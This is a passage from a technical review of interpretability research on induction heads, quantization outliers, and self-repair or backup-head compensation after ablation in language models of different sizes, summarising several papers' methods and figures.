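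*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar trend on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect at any size. Induction heads still matter in the largest of these models, perhaps because the task is so close to the repetition that defines them.

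### Balance at a fixed size

Testing whether size itself shifts the balance requires *matched training runs*, which differ in only one factor. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of building a 36-layer model. The first model had 36 separate layers from the start. The second began shallow and grew during training by duplicating its middle layers. The third ran a block of eight layers twice, so it had only 28 different layers. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

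Removing the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, both on tasks with examples in the prompt and in predicting later tokens. In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that formed while the model was still shallow. The grown model reached the same size and depth as the ordinary one, so the balance depends on how a model acquires its layers as well as how many it has. This makes size a less certain explanation for the trend that Yin and Steinhardt found, though it doesn't refute the trend itself.

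*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) varies model size and training data independently, so a change in the importance of induction-like heads can be traced to one or the other. It trains models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters with equal compute on four curricula, then removes either the most induction-like heads or the same number of random ones.

When two mechanisms coexist, the model may need both. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes translation prompts where function-vector heads carry the output language and another kind of head carries the meaning of the word. Removing either kind reduces accuracy by a similar amount because the model needs both, but a researcher who had only the ablations could mistake them for interchangeable routes. Copying each kind's outputs from another prompt distinguishes them, since the function-vector heads change the language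 of the answer and the other heads change its meaning.

### Outliers and 8-bit quantization

Engineers often *quantize* large models, storing their numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The aim is to leave behaviour unchanged, so a failure here means damage. A simple 8-bit method scales a set of numbers by its largest absolute value and rounds:

x₈ = round(127 · x / max|x|)

If the largest number is 3, a value of 0.2 becomes 8, which converts back to 0.19. If the largest is 60, the same 0.2 becomes 0 and its information is lost. One extreme value can therefore ruin the precision of all the others.

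Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found such values in large language models. They tested 8-bit quantization on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). In this table, the second column of results uses a separate scaling factor for each token's activations, and the third also keeps the extreme dimensions at 16 bits.

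| Parameters | Full precision | 8-bit | 8-bit, outliers at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.82 | 15.93 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

With plain 8-bit quantization, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter one. The cause was a few *outlier dimensions*, positions in the activation vector where values are up to 20 times larger than elsewhere. A 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. Because the same dimensions are extreme for most tokens, giving each token its own quantization scale doesn't help.

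The model depends on these dimensions. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. So an intervention that treats all dimensions alike, by rounding or by deleting a few, may be harmless in one model but badly damage another. Outliers could also distort the strength of a steering vector relative to the residual stream. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, six dimensions 20 times as large as the rest would account for over a third of the squared length.

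Dettmers and colleagues found the change between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. Between those sizes, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. But the 6-billion model was EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7-billion one came from Meta, so the models differed in more than size. When they plotted the outliers against perplexity instead of parameters, the sudden jump became a smooth curve. They suggest that researchers could use such curves in small models to detect a coming change.

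The table also suggests that the problem isn't entirely new in large models. Quantization also badly damaged the 125-million-parameter model, and keeping the outliers at 16 bits repaired that damage almost completely. A series of models with only the three middle sizes would have missed the damage at the smallest and largest sizes. To find the size at which the behavior changes, a researcher needs models from one developer that are closely spaced in size, and should measure both the damage and its suspected cause in each.

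### Is it size or training?

Simple 8-bit quantization ruins Meta's OPT-175B but does relatively little harm to BLOOM-176B, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues, 2023) argues that outliers result from training choices and are not an inherent product of scale.

They tested this with matched runs that kept the architecture fixed and varied weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off activations during training), gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each gradient) and the 16-bit number format. At 410 million parameters, quantization did almost no damage under any setting, so they moved up to 6 billion. There, quantization lowered average scores by 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1 and by 1.36% with a weight decay of 0.001. Gradient clipping reduced the damage and dropout increased it. Quantization also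 did more damage to models trained in fp16 than to those trained in bf16, which covers a wider range of values. That fits the two public models, since BLOOM used bf16 and OPT used fp16.

Ahmadian and colleagues then trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with the most favourable settings. Quantization reduced the largest model's average score by less than 0.3%. On three tasks, it lost 0.01%, compared with about 42% for the 66-billion-parameter OPT model.

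The 52-billion-parameter model is a clear counterexample to the claim that outliers must ruin quantization above 6.7 billion parameters. The matched runs are weaker evidence about what went wrong in OPT. The worst reported setting degraded performance by only 1.73%, nowhere near OPT's collapse, which may have required several settings together or a factor the runs didn't vary. The runs also couldn't confirm outlier counts as the explanation. None of the 6-billion-parameter variants had outlier dimensions by the 2022 definition, and looser definitions didn't clearly predict the damage.

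He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, brought the problem down to a size where experiments are cheap. They measured outliers by

kurtosis = average(s⁴) / [average(s²)]²

where s is the typical size of the activations in one dimension and the averages run over all dimensions. It equals 1 if all dimensions are equally large and rises to the number of dimensions if one dominates. In standard transformers of 130 million parameters, kurtosis rose during training by more than four orders of magnitude.

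They traced the outliers to an interaction between two standard choices: normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream, and optimizers like Adam, which give each weight its own step size. Removing the normalization layers, with other changes to keep training stable, greatly reduced the outliers. Using an optimizer that rotates the weights into different coordinates before taking Adam's steps did too.

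In a 125-million-parameter model, 8-bit quantization raised perplexity from 16.0 to 63.4 with the standard design, but only from 15.6 to 16.0 with the altered one. At 7 billion parameters, which is above the supposed break, kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the altered one, while the two had equal loss. That run used only 6 billion tokens, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 90 billion tokens gave a similar result. Wortsman and colleagues had reproduced training failures in small models in much the same way.

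Removing dropout made outliers and quantization damage worse in He and colleagues' standard 125-million-parameter model, but Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite at 6 billion parameters. The models also differed in data and other settings, so the effect of a single training choice may itself fail to transfer.

Later papers disagree on whether outliers serve a purpose. *S2D* (2026) calls their extreme size a preventable artifact of AdamW. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they are useful for rescaling. Normalization divides the whole vector by its length, so a few huge values shrink everything else, and the model can use this to control the size of its other features. Removing the outliers harms the model, but adding explicit gates that do the same rescaling reduces the outliers without harming it. The two positions are compatible if a model needs the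 rescaling but not the outliers. Zeroing them in a trained model would then be disastrous, as Dettmers and colleagues found, but a model trained with another way to rescale could do without them.

There has since been a similar dispute about the amount of training data. Two earlier studies had concluded that models become harder to quantize the more data they are trained on. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) tracked the error from 3- and 4-bit quantization during the training of public models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the error stayed fairly constant over trillions of tokens and rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall near the end of training.

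Longer and shorter runs lower the learning rate at different points, so the earlier comparisons couldn't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the learning rate schedule. To separate them, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate after different amounts of data, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. The quantization error was about the same for each amount.

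## Redundancy and self-repair after a component is removed

A large model can use the same mechanism as a small one, yet removing part of that mechanism may have little effect because other components compensate. Yin and Steinhardt couldn't fully rule this out when ablating induction heads had little effect in their larger models. Detecting compensation requires comparing what a component contributes with what the model loses without it.

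### Direct and total effects

A component affects the next-token prediction in two ways. Its output stays in the residual stream and so adds directly to the final score, or *logit*, of each possible next token. Later components also read that output, which changes what they output. The *direct effect* is the part of a token's logit that comes straight from the component's output, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is the change in the logit when the researcher ablates the component and recomputes the outputs of all later components.

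In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the direct and total effects of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a component can also disrupt the ones that depend on it.

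Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a measure:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, so that removing its contribution gives ΔDE = −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss. If the logit falls by 0.7, the formula gives −0.2, so the ablation also damaged later components. Repair and damage can happen at the same time in different components, and the formula gives only their net effect.

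### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied example is the name task that Tigges and colleagues used, where the model should answer "Mary", not "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced only what it sent directly to the logits with what it sent on a sentence with three unrelated names.

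Three name-mover heads raised the logit of "Mary" the most. Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attended to the name but lowered its logit. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, several heads that had contributed little began to copy the name. They called these heads backup name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the other heads compensate for losing the three name movers. Setting the outputs of the name movers to zero lowered the margin between the two names (the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John") by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, although these heads had directly contributed 2.52 to it.

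| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The margin also includes contributions from the MLP layers and the token vectors.)

By these numbers, the backup heads supply only about half of the repair, although researchers usually say that they take over. The other half comes from the remaining 133 heads, whose combined contribution rises by almost 1.2 logits. The negative name movers are among these heads and probably account for much of the rise, because they have less to counteract once the name movers are removed.

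### How common self-repair is

McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In their examples, ablating an attention layer made one later attention layer contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the most likely token also lowered it less. The model had trained without dropout, so this compensation can't be explained by the model learning to cope with randomly dropped activations.

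Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads instead of whole layers, on ordinary text instead of factual statements, and in several model families. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Ablating the same head might lead to almost no repair on one token and raise the correct token's logit on another.

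They think searches for circuits mostly still work despite this problem, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they rank near the top even when their effects are greatly underestimated. But the underestimate does matter to someone who wants to know how much an intervention changes behaviour. Estimates of compensation based on a handful of prompts can also be far off.

### Where the repair comes from

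Some self-repair happens without any component reacting. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. S then falls to a smaller value S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head whose output reaches only this last step, the change is

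Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

If the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term adds 0.30 and the second removes 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, so the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they set it to zero.

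Other repair comes from components that partly erase what earlier ones have written. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons in the last MLP layer of several models. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama, the most helpful of 11,008 neurons made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons do this on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens, so researchers may not be able to stop the repair by switching off a fixed set of neurons.

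Attention heads can also compensate for a removed component. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's logit, which keeps the model from copying too readily. When the heads behind the prediction are ablated, it has nothing to suppress, so the token's logit falls less than it otherwise would. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to this effect.

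Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put these sources into a single account. If D is the direct contribution lost and H is the fall in the margin, then

H = D − R − B − N

where R is the gain from weaker copy suppression, B the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N the effect of normalization. On the name task, they set to zero the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name. The model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss, of which R supplied 0.32 and B 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalization.

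Compensation can also occur when heads are degraded rather than deleted. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten such heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. They deliberately calibrated the rounding badly, so the result is weak evidence about how well quantization works in practice.

Only the backup heads look like spares, and even that is doubtful. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text when nothing is ablated. Feeding them the residual stream that the name movers normally read also makes them move names. Each layer may add whatever is missing from the partial prediction in the stream, so that a late head adds little when an earlier one has already supplied the missing information. This can't be true of every head, because induction heads and the heads that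 attend to the preceding token don't seem to have replacements.

### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. In their account, later components already oppose a component's signal in the intact model, and ablating that component stops the opposition. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares the model only with and without the signal. A component that switches on when the signal disappears gives the same result as one that has been responding in proportion to the signal all along.

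They therefore varied the signal in steps. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true, and each true statement had a false counterpart that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two neurons, the core, accounted for more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the counterpart, and m the midpoint between them. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

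a(λ) = m + λ·(a − a′)/2

where λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about truth, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite verdict.

Ablating the neuron means setting it to some value v, which corresponds to a dose of

λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′)

Suppose the activation is 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 2.5. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −1.7 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal. On the false statement it is a dose of +1.7, so the ablation strengthens the signal. Replacing the activation with its average does better over many statements, but in some pairs the two activations are so close that even this gave a dose with a magnitude of about 5.

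They then measured how much individual parts of later layers, mostly single neurons, contributed to the verdict at each dose. They replaced the neuron's activation with its value on the counterpart and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. The result, E, is positive if the neuron supports the verdict and negative if it opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose the law

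E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant *own* is the part of a neuron's contribution that doesn't depend on the core. The slope γ is how much the contribution changes with the core's signal. A neuron with a positive slope is called a *relay*, and one with a negative slope is called a *counterweight*.

One neuron in the Mistral model has an *own* of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It lowers the margin by 0.79 logits in the intact model and by 0.39 with the core at the midpoint, and has almost no effect with the core reversed. A researcher who set the core to the midpoint would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 logits and might well call that self-repair, even though the neuron's *own* and slope had not changed.

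Ahmad and colleagues chose their candidates from the weights alone, looking for parts that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. This test shows that those 68 parts depend on the core, but not that a straight line describes each of them well.

The evidence for a straight line comes from doses left out of the fit. Lines fitted at −1, 0 and +1 predicted 65% to 91% of the variance at −½ and +½, depending on the model. This required separate constants for true and false statements. With a single constant, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using each part's average.

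Both new doses lie between doses used for the fit, so any smooth curve should predict them fairly well. A quadratic curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the error, and the response levels off beyond −1. The experiment shows a smooth, roughly proportional response over the normal range of activations, which is good evidence that most of these parts don't work like switches but doesn't establish an exact law. Ahmad and colleagues also concede that some components may become active only after an ablation.

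The same test on GPT-2 small's name circuit changed the dose of two name movers. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the slopes of the seven backup heads tested add up to only −0.32. One of the three exceptions was the other negative name mover, whose response was curved. It receives most of the signal through head 10.7, and its response became a straight line once that head was controlled too.

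A counterweight can exist without opposing the right answer overall, as with the backup heads. In the intact model, their combined direct contribution to the right answer is positive, and it grows when the name movers are removed. Only the part of their output that depends on the name movers opposes the right answer.

Gong and colleagues have data that support this account, although they describe the backup heads as dormant. They scaled down the three name movers by a quarter at a time. The backup heads' outputs grew from 1.00 to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times their length in the intact model, with no sign of a threshold. These figures are averages over eight heads, so they could hide a head that switches on suddenly.

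If compensation is proportional to an intervention's effect, it weakens the intervention by the same fraction at every moderate strength, and a stronger intervention can recover some of the lost effect. The compensation should also be measurable with small changes that keep the model close to its normal state. But the small model probably compensates too, so compensation can explain the failed transfer only if it cancels a larger share of the effect in the large model.

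### Two estimates for normalization

According to Rushing and Nanda, normalization compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5%. The estimates differ mainly because the first study removed a head's contribution, while the second exchanged one normal activation for another. Removing a contribution tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, but exchanging activations doesn't necessarily do so. At high doses in two of the models, the norm increased on true statements, so normalization scaled down every other contribution.

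The percentages also measure different things. The 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect, with each token's value capped between 0 and 100%, and Rushing and Nanda treat it as a rough indication. The 4.5% is a share of the change in a single neuron, and is the largest among three selected neurons. Ahmad and colleagues say their result doesn't carry over to deletion, so both estimates may be right. Gupta and colleagues did delete heads, in GPT-2 XL, and found that normalization supplied about 14% of the repair. A researcher who sets heads to zero can check normalization's contribution by repeating the ablation with S fixed at its value from the intact run.

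### Freezing the suspected components

To test whether particular components are compensating, a researcher can stop them from reacting. This means recording their outputs in the intact model, ablating the target, and holding the suspects at the recorded outputs. The repair they carried is

L = m(target ablated) − m(target ablated, suspects frozen)

where m is the margin. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight backup heads and the margin fell by another 0.57. Freezing eight random heads cost 0.27 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a single random set would have been a poor control. Gupta and colleagues use heads that hardly respond to the ablation as their control.

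Freezing also blocks later components that carry part of the ablated head's normal effect. Suppose the ablated head works partly by sending a later head information about which name to copy. Without that information the later head should stop copying, and this lost copying is part of the ablated head's contribution. Freezing the later head at its recorded output puts the lost information back. So freezing a component that relays the ablated head's information raises the margin, freezing one that compensates for the ablation lowers it, and freezing a mixture of the two can leave it almost unchanged.

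If the researcher freezes everything after the target, only the direct effect remains, which isn't the effect the intervention would have had without compensation. A steering vector added at an early layer may act almost entirely through later layers, so freezing them all would make it look useless in any model. It is safer to freeze only components that, according to the explanation, play no role in producing the behaviour.

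A large loss can also be misleading. Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads ranked highest by a gradient-based method, none of which was a documented backup. This lowered the margin by 1.36 logits, more than twice as much as freezing the documented backups did. The loss shows that the margin depended on those eight heads being free to react, but not that they had taken over the name movers' function.

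### Removing the suspects together

Joint ablation avoids this problem because it doesn't restore any information from the intact run. The sign of redundancy is the damage beyond the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each separately did in total. If a large model no longer relied on name movers at all, removing every version of them should still do little damage.

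However, damage can also add up faster than expected because two disturbances push the model further from its normal state than one. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, controlled for this in image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers, which are another way of passing information between parts of an image. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its average. As a control, they added a change of the same size at the same place, but with its numbers shuffled so that it no longer matched what the layer had computed. A second control kept the numbers in place and flipped some of their signs.

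In the smallest model, ablating one layer lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly the same amount (the 90% interval for the difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points). Ablating single layers had therefore mostly measured how sensitive the network was to any disturbance at each location. In DeiT-Small, a classifier with only attention layers, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the control can detect the loss of something specific.

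Removing all the Mamba layers or all the attention layers together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each layer alone, far more than the controls could explain. This is good evidence that the layers had been compensating for each other. For pairs of neighbouring layers, however, controls that preserved the alignment between the two changes reproduced most of the excess. An interaction between two adjacent components is therefore weak evidence of redundancy without such a control, and the same may well be true of language models.

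### Conditional co-ablation

Joint ablation needs a list of suspects. Apart from the three name movers, GPT-2 small has 141 heads, which can form about three trillion groups of eight, so trying every group is impossible. In July 2026, Gong and colleagues proposed conditional co-ablation, which tests one candidate at a time, both with and without the primary heads. For a candidate u and a set S of primary heads, the score is

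score(u) = 𝓔(z_S − z_{S,u}) − 𝓔(z₀ − z_u)

Here z₀ stands for the intact model's logits, and the subscripts show which heads are missing. 𝓔 measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance over all tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change, just as it has no effect on the predictions. A backup head gets a high score because removing it matters much more once the primary heads are gone. A head whose removal matters equally with or without the primary heads scores zero, however important it is.

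They also prove that some measurements on the intact model can miss a backup completely. The proof uses a toy model with the output

z = base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w

where w is the change in the logits that the primary heads normally produce, q is 1 when they are present and 0 when they are not, and b is the backup's activation. With q = 1, b drops out of the formula. Removing the backup or changing its activation slightly then has no effect, just as if it were irrelevant. With q = 0, the backup supplies all of w. No score that uses only a component's activation, gradient or individual ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish this backup from a useless component.

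The same toy model suggests how the two 2026 accounts are compatible. If q falls gradually, the backup's contribution grows linearly, as 1 − q. A head can therefore show no contribution in the intact model and still follow the dose law, if its constant and slope happen to cancel at the normal dose.

The proof covers only perfectly dormant backups and those kinds of measurement. Real backup heads can be detected in other ways. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name identifies the backups very well without removing any component, though the researcher needs to know what a backup for this task would look like.

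On the name task, conditional co-ablation ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best standard measurement on the intact model did so 66.5% of the time. Measuring each head's importance only after removing the name movers gave 75.8%, so much of the improvement comes from subtracting the importance a head already had. The list of candidates still needs checking, because only four of the eight documented backups were in its top eight.

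The method might have picked out heads that react to any serious damage. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them harmed the task and changed the output. With these groups as the primary set, the score for finding the backups dropped to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage removing them does. Normalization doesn't explain the result either, since holding it fixed raised the score to 0.983.

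The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The ranking agreed with the repair measured by freezing in 11 of 12 tests covering several mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues used the method in eight other models to fill in missing parts of a circuit for repeated text. The heads it chose did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

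Conditional co-ablation is therefore most useful for making a shortlist, which the researcher can test by freezing or joint ablation. It is fast enough for fairly large models; scoring all 1,024 heads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took six minutes on one graphics processor. But the researcher first has to find the primary heads in the large model, because the method measures only what changes when those heads are missing.

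## Whether larger models compensate more

There is little evidence that larger models compensate more for interventions, and the most careful measurement so far suggests the opposite. Many researchers nevertheless expect them to, since larger models have more components that could do the same job and more layers in which to undo a change. *Architecture, Not Scale* calls this the standard assumption in research on circuits. The essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* applies a similar intuition to activation steering. It compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which people generally don't act on, and expresses doubt that anyone could steer a superintelligence effectively. If larger models do compensate more, compensation is an obvious possible cause whenever an intervention fails in one.

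### Repair after equal damage

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters, so small models have it too. They report no trend with size, but their measurements were unlikely to reveal one. A natural way to compare models is by the share of a head's direct effect that the rest of the model restores, but on many tokens that direct effect is close to zero. If a head contributes 0.01 to a logit and other components happen to shift by 0.1, the share is 1,000%, and a few such tokens can dominate the average. Rushing and Nanda filtered the tokens and capped the values to limit this problem, but warn that both choices strongly influenced the result.

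Gupta and colleagues got around this by comparing models after equal damage. They used six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same data in the same order. On the name task, they zeroed more and more of the heads that copy the right name. Removing ten heads damages some models more than others, so they compared the models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits to the margin between the two names. The table gives approximate values for the smallest and largest models.

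| Logits | 410 million | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by weaker copy suppression | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Restored by everything else | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fall in the margin | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The smallest model recovered all of the lost margin and ended slightly above where it started, while the largest recovered about a quarter. Most of the difference comes from copy suppression. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the copy-suppressing heads reduce the margin by 1.1 logits, so there is a lot of suppression to lift when the name-copying heads are removed. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they reduce it by only 0.2.

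Gupta and colleagues think larger models need less correction. When they measured the margin after each layer, it rose above its final value and then fell back to it in the four smaller models, but in the two largest it was highest at the output. During training, the size of this overshoot and the strength of copy suppression broadly rose and fell together. Nobody has yet changed one to see whether the other changes too.

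The other attention heads also compensated less in larger models. At a somewhat higher level of damage, about 0.8 logits, they repaired 80% of the damage that copy suppression had left in the smallest model and 9% in the largest. Repair was strong in the three smaller models, then fell fairly suddenly to about a tenth in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. Freezing selected backup heads showed that these heads protect the answer at every model size, so large models still compensate, but they restore less in total.

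The trend also appeared in OPT, another family of models, and when Gupta and colleagues quantized or pruned heads instead of ablating them. It suggests an unusual kind of failed transfer, in which a pruning method looks harmless in a small model because that model compensates so well, but damages a large one.

The evidence comes from a single task, with one training run per model size. All the Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens, so the 410-million-parameter model had about 29 times as much data per parameter as the 12-billion-parameter one. Copy suppression changes during training, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from this difference in data per parameter.

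### Counting heads in Pythia and Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (May 2026) measures how many attention heads a researcher must remove, starting with the most damaging, to destroy 80% of a model's performance. If larger models were more redundant, this number should rise with size. The tasks were the name task, completing repeated sequences of random tokens (which relies on induction heads), and recalling simple facts that every model in the family knew.

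| Model | Heads in total | Name task | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The smallest Pythia model can't do the repeated-token task. For the smallest Qwen model's facts, the paper's text gives 8 instead of 1.)

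Neither family shows a consistent trend with size. On repeated tokens, the count rises from 22 to 28 between the two larger Pythia models but falls as a share of all heads, from 6% to 3%. The result for facts depends on which facts the test includes. When each model was tested on the facts it knew, the Pythia counts were 135, 36 and 4, which would suggest that larger models are much less redundant.

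The gap between the families is far bigger, and *Architecture, Not Scale* attributes it to *grouped query attention*. In ordinary attention, which Pythia uses, each head computes its own queries, keys and values (the information it brings in). In grouped query attention, several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 28 heads and four shared sets per layer, so seven heads share each set. According to the paper, this sharing creates a bottleneck that matters more than a model's size. Most frontier models share keys and values in a similar way, so the paper predicts that they will be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

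Much of the contrast could come from the way the paper counts, however, because one removal disables more heads in Qwen than in Pythia. The paper's appendix notes that removing a shared set in Qwen disables every head that uses it, six or seven at once. On the name task, a single removal in Qwen therefore disables more heads than the two to five removed from Pythia. On repeated tokens, six removals in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen could disable as many as 42 heads, compared with 28 in the largest Pythia.

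The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure, and the facts test used a different prompt format for each. The paper acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

A more serious problem is that in the two larger Qwen models, the most damaging removals for both names and facts are in the first layer. Every later layer depends on its output, so a removal there that ruins two unrelated tasks may simply have broken the model. Removing the first layer's attention left the 1.5-billion model with 1.7% accuracy on facts. On the name task, removing the top head reversed the same model's preference, from a margin of 1.37 in favour of the right name to 1.03 in favour of the wrong one.

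The control for the name task removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that removing a head doesn't always matter, but not that the first-layer head has anything to do with names. A better control would remove other heads from the first layer, or add a shuffled change of the same size there, as Kousar and Zia did in image classifiers. Measuring the loss on ordinary text would also help. If that rises sharply too, the count of one is little evidence of how the model stores facts or tracks names.

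Even a sound count couldn't separate redundancy from self-repair, because *Architecture, Not Scale* doesn't compare direct and total effects.

### Image models and retrained models

Lin, Chen and colleagues (*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, 2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. They used a search algorithm to find the set of heads in its image encoder whose suppression most improved the matching. The search suppressed 31% of the heads in the base model, 34% in the large one and 40% in the largest. In a Chinese version of CLIP, the shares were 28%, 38% and 40%. Lin and colleagues take this as support for the intuition that larger models have more redundant heads.

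The share rises with model size in both versions, but it doesn't measure compensation. The algorithm searched for heads that make the model worse at the task, so suppressing them causes no loss for other heads to repair. Heads that make no difference can also end up in the suppressed set by chance. And suppressing more heads didn't bring larger gains. On one standard test of finding images from descriptions, the average score rose by 2.6 points in the base model and 1.9 in the largest.

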